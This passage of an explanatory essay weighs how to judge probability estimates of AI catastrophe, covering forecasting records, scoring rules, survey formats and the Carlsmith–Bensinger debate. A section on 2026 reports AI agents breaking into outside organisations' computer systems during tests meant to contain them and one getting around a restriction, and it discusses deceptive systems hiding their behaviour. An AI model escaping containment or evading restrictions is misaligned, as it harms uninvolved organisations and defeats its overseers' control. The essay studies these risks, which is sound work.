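| Current or past fact | New technologies have always led to countermeasures | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value | Human extinction would be unacceptable | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Definitions account for the remaining 4% or so. Causal claims and forecasts together make up about two-thirds of the roots, far more than their share of the premises. Facts cause much less disagreement than you would expect from how often people mention them. This suggests that optimists and pessimists mostly agree on facts and values but expect different things to follow from them, which looks more like a difference in judgement than a lack of evidence.

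The study draws on podcast guests, who are not a representative sample of estimators and few of whom are working out a probability as they talk. It also counts a guest once for each argument they make. Speakers left 42.5% of their value premises unstated, so the language models had to infer them from the rest of the argument. Two people checked the extraction of 200 arguments and had no reservations about 196, but this check did not cover how the models classified the disagreements.

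Sorting a disagreement by type also doesn't show whether either person has made a mistake, and the researchers didn't try to judge whether any argument was sound. A causal claim can rest on careless reasoning as easily as a factual one. The study compares Yann LeCun, who puts the risk close to zero, with Roman Yampolskiy, who is almost certain of doom. Both treat extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with good systems protecting people from bad ones. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves and thinks there would be no second chance after an existential failure. A critic who suspects an error in either estimate could examine these claims, starting by asking each man what would make him give up his view.

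## Compare the estimators' records on questions that have resolved

Estimators' records on resolved questions may help others decide whether to trust a low probability of an AI catastrophe. Nobody will learn whether 0.1% or 20% was the better estimate in time to use the answer, but people who give such estimates often also forecast wars, elections and AI test scores, and many of those questions have resolved. How much a record can show depends mostly on how many questions it covers and how rare the events were.

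### How many questions it takes

Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 100 independent events. If such events really happen 5% of the time, the chance that one or none of them happens is

0.95<sup>100</sup> + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95<sup>99</sup> ≈ 0.6% + 3.1% ≈ 3.7%.

Suppose a forecaster gave each of 100 independent events a 1% chance. If such events really happen 1% of the time, the chance that at most one of the 100 happens is about 74%. If they happen 5% of the time, it is about 3.7%. A result of one or none is therefore about 20 times as likely at a true rate of 1% as at 5%. Five or more would be strong evidence that the forecaster's estimates were too low, because the chance of that is about 0.3% at a true rate of 1% and 56% at 5%.

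| Number of events given 1% | Chance of one or none if the true rate is 1% | Chance of one or none if the true rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.6% | 91.4% |
| 50 | 91.1% | 27.9% |
| 100 | 73.6% | 3.7% |
| 200 | 40.5% | 0.04% |

Ten resolved questions provide almost no evidence, and testing lower estimates takes much longer records. If somebody says 0.1% when the true rate is 1%, a critic needs about 300 questions to detect the error, because even at 1% there is a 5% chance that none of the 300 events happens. If somebody says one in a million when the true rate is one in 100,000, the critic needs about 300,000.

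The events also have to be independent. If a hundred questions about which countries will join a war all depend on whether the war starts, they test an estimator little more than one question would.

A single question about catastrophe can't test a low estimate in this way. If there has been no AI catastrophe by 2070, someone who put the probability at 0.1% will have given what happened a 99.9% chance, and someone who put it at 5% will have given it 95%. That favours the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.05. The same outcome would count for more against very high estimates. An estimate of 80% leaves only a 20% chance of no catastrophe, so the outcome would favour 5% over 80% by a factor of almost five.

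Even a long record may fail to reveal carelessly low probabilities, because of how tournaments score forecasts. Many use the Brier score, which squares the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. If an event has a true probability of 1%, forecasting 2% worsens the expected score by 0.0001, and forecasting one in a million worsens it by almost exactly as much. A forecaster could therefore give rare events probabilities that are wrong by a factor of 10,000 and still win the tournament.

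Logarithmic scoring penalizes such mistakes much more heavily, because the penalty grows without limit as the probability given to what happened approaches zero. In the same example, saying one in a million instead of the true probability adds about 26 times as much to the average penalty as saying 2% does. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) mentions logarithmic scoring as a suitable rule for forecasts of extreme risks.

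### Records at low probabilities

Superforecasters earned their reputation in a tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011. To separate good forecasters from bad ones, the organisers chose events that experts thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. One question was whether the Assad government would fall in 2013. According to Tetlock and colleagues, the winning programme's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its competitors.

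This is strong evidence of skill on questions of that kind. But Tetlock and colleagues, who helped run the programme, see sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer. They wrote in 2022 that nobody had tested whether teams selected and trained this way could cope with extreme risks.

Nassim Taleb and other critics had dismissed the programme as useless for judging extreme risks. They argued that it might take centuries to find out who is well calibrated about such events, so trying to improve forecasts of them only distracts from preventing disasters. Tetlock and colleagues answered that nobody can prepare for every imaginable disaster, so anyone who picks which ones to prepare for is already relying on a rough judgement of probability. This is a good reason to try to improve such judgements, but it doesn't support any particular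 low estimate.

The same tournament provides some evidence about very confident forecasts. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*. On average, the forecasters were 65.4% confident in the outcome they thought most likely, and they were right 63.3% of the time. They were more overconfident when they were very sure. Forecasts made with 95% confidence came true 90% of the time, and those made with complete certainty came true only 84% of the time.

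Being 95% sure that something won't happen means giving it a 5% chance. If the forecasters made the same errors about things they expected not to happen, the events they gave 5% happened about 10% of the time. That doesn't justify doubling everyone's 5%, because the question writers had tried to leave out events that were nearly certain either way, so a forecaster who was 95% sure was usually disagreeing with them. The same person might do much better on a more ordinary mix of easy and hard questions. The figures also cover all the participants, most of whom were not superforecasters.

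Training helped, too. Moore and colleagues found that forecasters who worked alone were overconfident by 4.3 percentage points without training and by 2.0 points after an hour of it. Trained forecasters who worked in teams were overconfident by 0.7 points. Forecasters' ratings of their own expertise on a question had little to do with their accuracy or calibration.

Other research suggests the opposite bias. In experiments since the 1940s, people have tended to overestimate low probabilities, including the professors in one early experiment, some of whom were mathematicians and statisticians. A critic therefore can't assume that an estimate is too low just because it is low, or that its author has already erred on the side of caution.

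### How the response format changes small numbers

People may not have a settled probability for a very unlikely event until somebody asks for one. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a survey of the American public. The median respondent gave a 2% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, between the superforecasters' and the experts' answers.

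The researchers then gave the same people a list of known probabilities, such as a one in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median was now one in 30 million, 600,000 times lower than before. This is the near-millionfold difference that Grace and colleagues cite. Because the researchers changed both the examples and the form of the answer, the comparison doesn't show which mattered more.

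In a further survey, the researchers removed the lowest probabilities from the list, and several respondents chose the lowest one left. Karger thinks they may have been badly calibrated, or may just have wanted to say that the risk was very low. In the second case, it would be wrong to treat their "one in 30 million" as a considered estimate and compare it with somebody else's 2%.

The same problem can make a number too high. Karger recalls a podcast on which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, was asked about the chance of AI causing human extinction. She said she had to be an optimist, and suggested about 15%. Someone used to everyday percentages may think 15% is small, although it would be an enormous risk of extinction.

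Another disadvantage of "1 in X" is that readers may think one in 700 is more likely than one in 500, because 700 is the larger number. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns of this and suggests that, for probabilities below 1%, frequencies with a fixed total, such as 3 in 10,000, may be easier to understand than percentages with decimals. Its advice is about presenting risks, but the same format could help when asking people to estimate them.

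A critic can use this to test an estimate by asking for the probability first as a percentage and later as a number out of a million, and then asking the estimator to rank the event among risks with known frequencies. If the answers differ a thousandfold, the low number came from the format rather than a stable belief about AI. High estimates need the same test, since someone who says 10% because it is a round number might also change their answer.

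Researchers can test which formats work best by asking about rare events with known frequencies, such as Americans dying from bee or wasp stings. When Rodriguez and Harris spoke to Karger, early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats produced more accurate answers than others. The institute had not yet repeated the public survey's experiment with superforecasters or experts. The format probably affects these groups less, because they have more practice with probabilities or firmer opinions about AI, but nobody knew how much less.

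### The AI questions of the 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offers the best opportunity so far to compare forecasts of AI with estimates of catastrophe. Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions, ranging from AI test scores in the next few years to human extinction by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the forecasts on the 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025.

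Both groups underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score that AI reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
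| The score on QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI performing at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each result about two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four questions were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how quickly language models improved, and a person who expected rapid improvement would have done well on all of them. The evidence therefore probably favours the experts by a ratio much closer to that for a single question.

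The experts' advantage disappeared when the institute looked at all the subjects together. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have been at about the third percentile of the tournament's participants.

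Individual forecasters did not, however, beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Someone who always predicts no disaster will have an excellent record until one happens. A good record from uneventful years is therefore weaker support for a low estimate of the probability of catastrophe than it appears.

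The institute also compared the participants' accuracy in predicting events with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations for AI and the other threats were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. By contrast, participants who were better at predicting one another's forecasts had tended to give lower probabilities of catastrophe.

This may be because the test was weak. A question can only show which of two people forecasts better if they gave different answers to it. Before the results came in, Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that people who disagreed about existential risk had made surprisingly similar short-term forecasts. He also pointed out that an exponential curve looks much like a flat line at first, so people who expect very different futures may agree about the next few years.

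More of the questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by a factor of nine. If he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.09. The institute concluded in 2026 that recent test scores suggested the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

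### Forecasts that came too early

People have also expected technology to advance much faster than it did. The same tournament provides two examples from climate technology.

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

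The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them less wrong about AI but more wrong about climate technology. Perhaps specialists tend to expect a lot from the technology they study, and this happened to help them on AI. If so, their better AI forecasts are weaker evidence that they understand AI than they seem in the first table.

Some of the best-known researchers in AI have made the same mistake. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within twenty years. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ radiologists and train new ones. Hinton partly misjudged how quickly a job changes once a machine can do some of its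 tasks, and a forecast of AI catastrophe could go wrong in the same way.

Forecasts of disaster can also be wrong. In 1968, the biologist Paul Ehrlich warned in *The Population Bomb* that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed far fewer, partly because farmers were already adopting more productive crops. Ehrlich had noticed a real problem but underestimated what people would do about it. People remember these cases because the forecasts were so wrong, so they don't show how often such forecasts fail.

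Forecasters now expect AGI sooner than they used to. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier between two surveys conducted a year apart, and that forecasts from prediction markets and models based on computing power have also moved earlier. But these revisions don't resolve the question of when AGI will arrive. The forecasters have all seen the same news, and if progress slows, they may turn out to have overreacted to it. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses.

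### What fast progress changes in a low estimate

Faster progress most directly affects the first of Carlsmith's six premises, that the relevant systems will become possible and affordable to build by 2070. How much it raises someone's overall estimate depends on how low their probability for that premise was.

| Estimator | Probability of the first premise | Product of the premises | Product if the first premise were certain |
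|---|---|---|---|
| David Wallace | 10% | 1.7% | 17% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Joe Carlsmith | 65% | 5.1% | 7.9% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 0.000022% | 0.000029% |

Evidence of fast progress could therefore greatly change Wallace's estimate, but it would leave Thorstad's at about one in 3.4 million. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report in 2023 gave the first premise a probability of 80%. If they became certain of it and changed nothing else, their overall estimate would rise from 1% to 1.25%. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration likewise gave a 90% chance of very capable AI by 2100, so they could accept that they had underestimated the speed of progress and still think catastrophe very unlikely.

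Faster progress can also affect the later premises, since people would have less time to make the systems safe or prepare for them. If the superforecasters also doubled their probability that the damage would grow into the disempowerment of humanity, their total would reach 2.5%. This is a large change relative to 1%, but it comes from an argument about how much time people need. The test scores don't show whether humanity would lose control of the systems that achieved them.

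The errors may also show how a person forecasts. Many sceptics assume that the world usually changes slowly, and they use this assumption to judge both how fast AI will improve and how likely a sudden catastrophe is. If it has failed several times on AI, they have some reason to rely on it less. Dropping it altogether would go too far, because predicting no change was hard to beat across the tournament's questions as a whole.

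### The incidents and pauses of 2026

People got more direct evidence about control in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests that should have contained them. Both companies paused some of their training or testing. OpenAI later resumed its work, then paused again after finding in September that another agent had got around a restriction.

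Someone with a high estimate can point out that developers with skilled staff and strong reasons to be careful failed more than once to contain their own systems. The failures affected real organisations that had not agreed to take part. If companies can't reliably contain today's agents, they may be even less able to contain more capable ones, which might also be better at hiding what they are doing. The pauses were voluntary, and competition could make the next one shorter.

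Someone with a low estimate can point to the same events as evidence that people notice failures and respond to them. The damage was far less than Carlsmith's trillion dollars, yet companies with a lot of money at stake stopped some of their most important work. People may well react more strongly to larger failures. An agent may also break into a system for a narrow purpose, such as doing better on a test, without seeking lasting power.

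Both readings can be right, and their effect on an estimate depends on the weight each deserves. Suppose someone starts at 5% and thinks the break-ins were three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that avoids it. If they think the pauses were twice as likely in a world that avoids catastrophe, the two together multiply their odds of catastrophe by 1.5 and raise their estimate to about 7.3%. If they think the pauses were four times as likely in such a world, the two multiply the odds by 0.75 and lower the estimate to 3.8%.

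Soares and Carlsmith also disagree about whether people would act on warning shots, and the pauses fit Carlsmith's more hopeful view somewhat better. But the pauses stopped only some kinds of training for a few weeks, which is much less than a ban, and Soares was mainly thinking of failures that do enormous damage and of whether governments would act.

These events can count towards someone's forecasting record only if they wrote down probabilities beforehand. Otherwise, a pessimist could claim afterwards to have expected the break-ins, and an optimist could claim to have expected the pauses. People who disagree about the risk could avoid this problem next time by recording now their probabilities that another company's agents will break into an outside system within a year, that the company will detect the break-in before the victim does, and that any pause will last more than six months.

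## Weigh the claim that only an error could produce so low a number

A critic can sometimes tell that a calculation is wrong just from its answer. If a pupil averages five exam marks and gets a number higher than any of them, there is a mistake somewhere, even if nobody finds it. Bensinger reasoned similarly about Carlsmith's 5%. He suspected the multiple-stage fallacy, but his main reason for thinking the method was faulty was the number itself. Unlike the limits of an average, though, what counts as a reasonable answer about AI is disputed.

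In his reply in the thread under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith divided the objection into three parts:

1. A 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 means 95% confidence that there won't be one, which is too much confidence.
2. If the world were heading for catastrophe by default, it would look as it does now. If the present world can't raise somebody's estimate above 5%, it is hard to see what could.
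3. A careful study that gives only 5% to something that looks like the default must contain more than an ordinary slip, so there is probably a mistake in its method.

The third part relies on a general principle. Bensinger wrote that if the answer to a question is X, and someone works hard on it and weighs everything carefully, they shouldn't finish 94% confident that the answer is not X. (He used 94% because Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for routes outside the six premises.)

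### Bensinger's caveats and the urn

Bensinger added in the same comment that a full version of his objection would have to go into the details of Carlsmith's argument. In a second comment, he worried that it might be rude to call a careful analysis's conclusion "just too wrong" without offering an equally detailed analysis or challenging specific premises. He also gave what he called an obvious reply to his own argument, which was that someone can study an urn for months, learn that it contains balls of seventeen colours, and end up about 95% confident that the next ball won't be magenta.

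If an urn holds equal numbers of balls in 17 colours, the chance of drawing magenta is 1 in 17, or 5.9%. The person who gives that figure has made no mistake, even if the ball drawn is magenta. Someone could spend months learning what is in the urn and still not know which ball will come out.

So Bensinger's principle holds only when people can find the answer through study. If the evidence available in 2021 was enough to settle how hard alignment is and how people will respond to danger, a careful study that reached the wrong conclusion probably contained a mistake. But the outcome may also depend on things nobody could have known in 2021, such as who will run the leading AI companies in 2040, or whether an early failure will frighten governments. In that case, a careful person might have been unable to reach an estimate far above 5%, even if a catastrophe later happens.

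### Is 5% as bold as 95%?

Bensinger was arguing against a habit of treating high probabilities of catastrophe as extreme and low ones as conservative. Probabilities of 5% and 95% both imply odds of 19 to 1, against catastrophe or in favor of it. Christiano answered that specific events mostly don't happen, so the two numbers aren't equally bold. Bensinger and Christiano are each right for a certain starting probability. The table shows how far evidence would have to move someone's odds to reach 5% or 95%.

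| Starting probability | Change in odds needed to reach 5% | Change in odds needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | up 53 times | up about 19,000 times |
| 5% | none | up 361 times |
| 50% | down 19 times | up 19 times |
| 90% | down 171 times | up 2.1 times |

The two estimates are equally bold only for someone who starts at 50%. That can't be the right starting point for every unstudied threat. Anyone who gave 50% to each of ten unrelated threats would have to put humanity's chance of surviving them all at about 0.1%. Even a minimum of 5% per threat fails if the list is long enough, because a hundred unrelated threats at 5% each leave a 0.6% chance of survival.

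Bensinger, however, started from the view that present trends led to catastrophe, not from ignorance. That puts him near the bottom row, where 5% is by far the bolder estimate. Christiano started nearer the top. The complaint about confidence therefore depends on where a person ought to start, and someone who starts elsewhere has no reason to accept it.

Carlsmith took the complaint seriously and was open to 5% being too low, though at times it seemed too high to him. He thought people had to look at the evidence for the particular threat in question. The argument that it would be strange to be so confident that some particular thing won't kill or disempower everyone did not seem forceful to him on its own.

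Bensinger also argued that uncertainty is no reason for optimism. In 2017 the careers charity 80,000 Hours put the risk of a severe catastrophe from machine intelligence within 100 years between 1% and 10%, and he replied that if AI is hard to forecast, the range should be wider. This is a good point about ranges, and Carlsmith's, from 0.1% to 40%, was much wider. A wide range also limits how low the central figure can be. If Carlsmith thought there was a one in ten chance that 40% was the right estimate, that possibility alone would contribute four percentage points, and the rest of the range would have to average about 1% to keep the total at 5%.

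Carlsmith agreed that someone who wants to be cautious should focus on the higher estimates, especially when the numbers are so unstable. But he wanted to keep this caution separate from his best guess, because raising a number to be on the safe side misleads people too.

### What a world heading for catastrophe would look like

The second part of the objection includes a question that anyone with a low estimate should be able to answer: what evidence would raise it? Carlsmith's first answer was that his estimate would go up if his reasons against expecting catastrophe turned out to be weaker than he thought. In practice that could mean learning that:

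- the relevant systems will arrive sooner than he expected
- narrow, short-sighted or tightly restricted systems, or ones that don't plan, can't do most of the work that people want from AI
- ordinary efforts in training and testing don't remove power-seeking
- systems that would seek power still look attractive enough to deploy
- small failures don't lead people to correct the problem
- systems with uneven abilities can do enormous damage anyway
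- developers have weaker incentives than he assumed to avoid ruinous deployments.

He also described evidence that wouldn't require him to judge the arguments himself. A body of experts as large and well established as climate scientists, with equally good models and an equally clear understanding of the mechanism, might agree on a much higher figure. Or people with a record of correctly predicting such catastrophes decades in advance might give this one more than 5%.

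Much of the evidence in the list could appear before a catastrophe, but two kinds might not. A record of predictions made decades ahead takes many decades to build, and a science of AI risk as mature as climate science may not exist by 2070 whether or not a catastrophe is coming. If Carlsmith had refused to change his estimate without such evidence, his method would have been faulty. But he offered these as sufficient reasons to change it, not as requirements, and he doubled his estimate a year later without having either.

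Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, answered the same question with his own list. He looked for facts about people and institutions that are relevant to how AI systems and their developers will behave.

| Question about AI | What Shah would expect to see if doom were likely |
|---|---|
| Will AI systems want to take over? | People pursue power and survival much harder: they do far more research on ageing, rarely take holidays except to recover for work, and leave money to their children only on conditions |
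| Can people coordinate to prevent the danger? | A nuclear war some time after the Second World War, many more plane crashes, and trade unions that never worked |
| Will AI systems be general enough to take over? | An economy that rewards generality over specialisation, with universities that teach students to be more intelligent instead of offering separate subjects |

Shah said that he hadn't thought about the list for long, that it covered only additional evidence, and that he wasn't denying existing evidence such as the botched response to Covid-19. He was more hopeful than Bensinger to begin with. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (August 2019), he gave a very rough 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from those who focus on the long-term future. His main reason was that AI would probably develop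 gradually, so researchers could correct problems as they appeared.

Some items on his list are stronger evidence than others. Safe air travel is evidence that people can make a dangerous technology reliable, but engineers achieved this by investigating crashes, and Soares expects the first AI failure on a comparable scale to be the last. People's fondness for holidays is weaker evidence about AI, because nobody trained people to pursue a single goal. A world could also have good airlines, working unions and no nuclear war and still fail at this problem.

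Still, the list is a reply to Bensinger's claim that a doomed world would look just like ours. Suppose Shah's observations, taken together, are two-thirds as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. A 50% estimate of catastrophe would then fall to 40%, and a 5% estimate to about 3.4%. Someone whose estimate already accounts for these observations should not lower it again.

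If Bensinger is right that the two kinds of world look exactly alike so far, what people see today should not change anyone's estimate, whether they started at 5% or 90%. Bensinger asked why anybody would be confident of a low probability if they wouldn't expect to see more evidence in a doomed world. In that case, they must have started with a low one, and they need to defend that starting point, as he needs to defend his.

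### Would the method detect a catastrophe that was coming?

Carlsmith suspected that the core of the objection was that he should show his way of forming beliefs would give catastrophe a significant probability if catastrophe were really coming. He thought this demand might well have some merit, but found it hard to state in general terms.

Carlsmith questioned Bensinger's objection with the example of Bob, who has been wrong in 99 of his last 100 predictions and now makes another. Someone could ask Bob's listener to show that their method would detect it if Bob were right this time, even though the world would look just as it does now. Carlsmith thought this standard was too tough, because the listener should give Bob a low probability of being right even in the case where he is. He asked Bensinger for a version of the objection that didn't also apply to Bob.

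Philosophers have studied a similar demand as a possible requirement for knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* describes the version Robert Nozick published in 1981, called the *sensitivity condition*. Under this condition, a person knows something by a certain method only if they would not believe it by that method if it were false. The belief that AI won't cause a catastrophe by 2070 fails the condition if the evidence in 2021 would have looked the same with a catastrophe coming, because Carlsmith's method would still have given safety a 95% probability.

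A belief can fail the sensitivity condition even when the probability behind it is correct. Someone with one of a million lottery tickets believes that it will lose. They would believe the same thing before the draw if it were the winning ticket, so the belief isn't sensitive, and many philosophers would say that they don't *know* the ticket will lose. But they are right to give it a 99.9999% chance of losing, and lowering that to 50% so as not to miss a win would be a serious error. After the draw they can check the winning number in a newspaper, which would have printed a different number if their ticket had won. No comparable evidence exists yet for AI. Failing the sensitivity condition would show that Carlsmith doesn't know humanity is safe, which he never claimed, but it wouldn't settle whether 5% was the right credence.

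A good method also needs more than sensitivity. According to Oxford Bibliographies, Nozick paired sensitivity with an *adherence condition*, which requires that the person would believe the claim if it were true. Somebody who predicts doom whatever the evidence meets this condition, since they will believe in every catastrophe that is really coming, but they fail on sensitivity because they will also believe in catastrophes that aren't.

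A calibrated forecaster can also be 95% confident of the wrong answer without making an error, because events they give a 5% probability happen one time in twenty.

Bensinger's principle has more force when good evidence exists. Suppose a calibrated forecaster studies 100 threats and gives 80 of them a 5% probability and the other 20 a 60% probability. About 4 of the first group and 12 of the second happen, so the forecaster gave a high probability to three-quarters of the disasters that occurred. If the evidence had been too poor to tell the threats apart, the same forecaster would have had to give all 100 about 16%, and would have considered every disaster that occurred unlikely. A critic who expects a sound method to detect a coming catastrophe is therefore assuming that the evidence can distinguish worlds where it happens from worlds where it doesn't.

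The critic can avoid the problem with Bob by falling back on a weaker demand, the test with imagined evidence, which requires only that the estimate rise when the evidence gets stronger. Bob's listener passes if they would believe him that the kitchen is on fire when they could also smell smoke.

Yudkowsky has a harsher test, which Bensinger quoted in the thread. He rejects any rule for reasoning about high-impact scenarios if following it would ruin the planet when such a scenario is real. A rule that caps the probability of every unprecedented event at 1% fails this test if people would ignore a 1% risk. An estimate of 5% can pass, because a 5% chance of losing everything is a good reason to work hard on prevention, and that work may succeed if the danger is real.

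### The inference to error in Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a method is flawed once we know that it has produced a low number. Let F be the claim that the method is flawed and L the fact that it gave a low number. Then

P(F|L) = P(F) × P(L|F) / (P(F) × P(L|F) + P(not F) × P(L|not F)).

Suppose a critic thinks that 30% of methods for estimating such risks are flawed, and that flawed ones give a low number 60% of the time. The critic is also certain that the evidence favours a high risk, so a sound method would give a low number only 5% of the time. The chance of a flaw is then

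0.30 × 0.60 / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 0.18 / 0.215 ≈ 84%.

A critic with these beliefs is right to suspect an error before finding one. But the 5% holds only if the critic is certain that the evidence favours a high risk, which is the question in dispute. Suppose the critic is only 50% sure of this, and thinks that if the evidence doesn't favour a high risk, a sound method would give a low number 80% of the time. A sound method then gives a low number with probability 0.50 × 0.05 + 0.50 × 0.80, or 42.5%. The chance of a flaw drops to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.70 × 0.425), or about 38%, which is not much above the critic's initial 30%.

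| Critic's confidence that the evidence favours a high risk | Chance of a flaw after seeing the low number | Critic's own confidence after seeing the low number |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84% | 100% |
| 90% | 67% | 72% |
| 75% | 52% | 47% |
| 50% | 38% | 23% |
| 25% | 30% | 9% |

At a confidence of about 27%, a low number doesn't change the chance of a flaw. Below that, it makes a flaw slightly less likely, because sound methods would then give low numbers more often than flawed ones.

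The last column is easy to forget. If there is a reasonable chance that the method is sound, its low number is also evidence that the critic has misread the situation. A critic who begins 75% confident should come down to 47%, on the same assumptions that make a flaw more likely than not. Only a critic who was certain beforehand can put the whole disagreement down to the other person's mistake. (The calculation also assumes that flawed methods ignore the evidence completely. If flawed methods respond to it a little, the low number lowers the critic's confidence further.)

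The objection is therefore only as strong as the critic's independent grounds for expecting a high risk. Soares had such grounds. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he called 5% "much too low" and then set out to identify where he and Carlsmith disagreed. Carlsmith could answer each point, and readers can judge the answers without first accepting that the number is absurd.

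### Reasons to suspect low numbers in general

A critic can also strengthen the inference by showing that flawed methods are common, as Bensinger tried to do. He thought that effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, had a history of understating AI risk and the chance that AI would soon have large effects. For example, Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2016 that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. Bensinger accepted that this minimum was enough to justify the actions Karnofsky had in mind, but thought readers would remember it as the estimate.

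Bensinger described how someone might arrive at a low number. They start with a fairly accurate impression of the danger, then worry that saying "25%" or "70%" will make them look like a crackpot. So they look for a way to justify something between 1% and 10%, which lets them say that disaster is unlikely but worth preventing. Bensinger admitted that he didn't know whether this applied to Carlsmith, and that it was rude to open a conversation by psychologising.

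If many people do this, the critic should start with a higher chance of a flaw. In the example with the half-confident critic, raising that chance from 30% to 50% increases the result from 38% to 59%. But estimates can be biased in both directions. A commenter, Ryan Carey, put several of the lower public estimates at around 3% and those of AI safety researchers at around 30%. He pointed out that giving a low number protects a person's reputation, and that people who choose to work on AI safety are already unusually worried.

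Another commenter, Max Daniel, thought even this selection was hard to interpret. If everyone's estimate is the truth plus some random error, the people who happen to get high estimates will go into AI safety, and their numbers will be too high. But if some people are better at noticing warning signs, they may go into the field early because they are right.

Carlsmith said he had tried neither to understate nor to overstate the risk, though he thought it hard to eliminate biases in either direction. He also published his six probabilities, his range and his doubts, so a reader who suspects that he skewed the numbers, even unconsciously, can look for the premise where he did it. A skewed premise would be better evidence of bias than the habits of a movement.

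### When the objection succeeds

A low number is good evidence of a mistake when a sound method would rarely produce it, whichever way the evidence points. A figure of 5% for a disputed question about the next fifty years isn't good evidence of a mistake, since careful people often arrive at it, but a much lower figure may be. Suppose sound methods give less than one in a million for such questions 0.1% of the time if the evidence favours a high risk and 2% of the time if it doesn't, while flawed methods do so 5% of the time. Even the critic who is only half sure should then put the chance of a flaw at about 67%. This doesn't apply to lotteries or coin tosses, where sound methods routinely produce tiny probabilities.

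The objection also succeeds if the critic and the estimator share the evidence that makes the number surprising. Anyone who knew how much Carlsmith expected to fear the relevant systems could have told him in 2021 that his 8% conditional risk was inconsistent with that expectation. When he later corrected the mismatch, his odds of catastrophe at least doubled. To that extent, Bensinger was right that the estimate was too low. But doubling the odds is the sort of correction that follows an ordinary misjudgement, and reaching even 50% would have required multiplying the original odds by 19.

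Suspicion of an error should also weaken when people search for one and don't find it. Suppose a search finds 70% of flaws and never reports one that isn't there. If it finds nothing, the 84% falls to about 61% and the 38% to about 15%. A critic who was only half sure of a flaw should then mostly give up the idea, though one who was certain from the start can go on believing in it for a long time.

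Someone who finds an error in a 5% estimate still has to redo the estimate without it, and the result could be 4% or 40%.

### The same objection to very high estimates

All three parts of the objection apply to high estimates too. Bensinger's conditional estimate of more than 95% is at least as bold, by his own measure, as an estimate of 5%. Yampolskiy's 99.9% means odds of 999 to 1 in favor of catastrophe, a ratio about 53 times as large as the 19 to 1 against it implied by Carlsmith's 5%. If extreme confidence is a sign of a faulty method, Yampolskiy's estimate is a much stronger sign than Carlsmith's.

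A sceptic can also point out that if humanity were going to be fine, the world might well look as it does now, with capable systems, a few alarming failures and no disaster. Someone who agrees with *The Problem* that extinction is the default unless governments halt the technology should be able to say what progress in alignment research, or how many years of experience with powerful systems, would change their mind even if no government acted. Many worried people can do this. The concerned group in the adversarial collaboration, for instance, would have become much less worried if experts it had chosen agreed on a theoretical solution to alignment.

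A pessimist fails this test if they treat bad behaviour by AI systems as confirming the danger and good behaviour as showing only that the systems are hiding it. Suppose someone puts the probability of catastrophe at 95% and thinks there is a 30% chance that next year's systems will misbehave seriously, which would raise their estimate to 97%. They must then lower it to about 94% if the systems behave well. The reduction can be small, since a deceptive system would behave well too, but it can't be zero.

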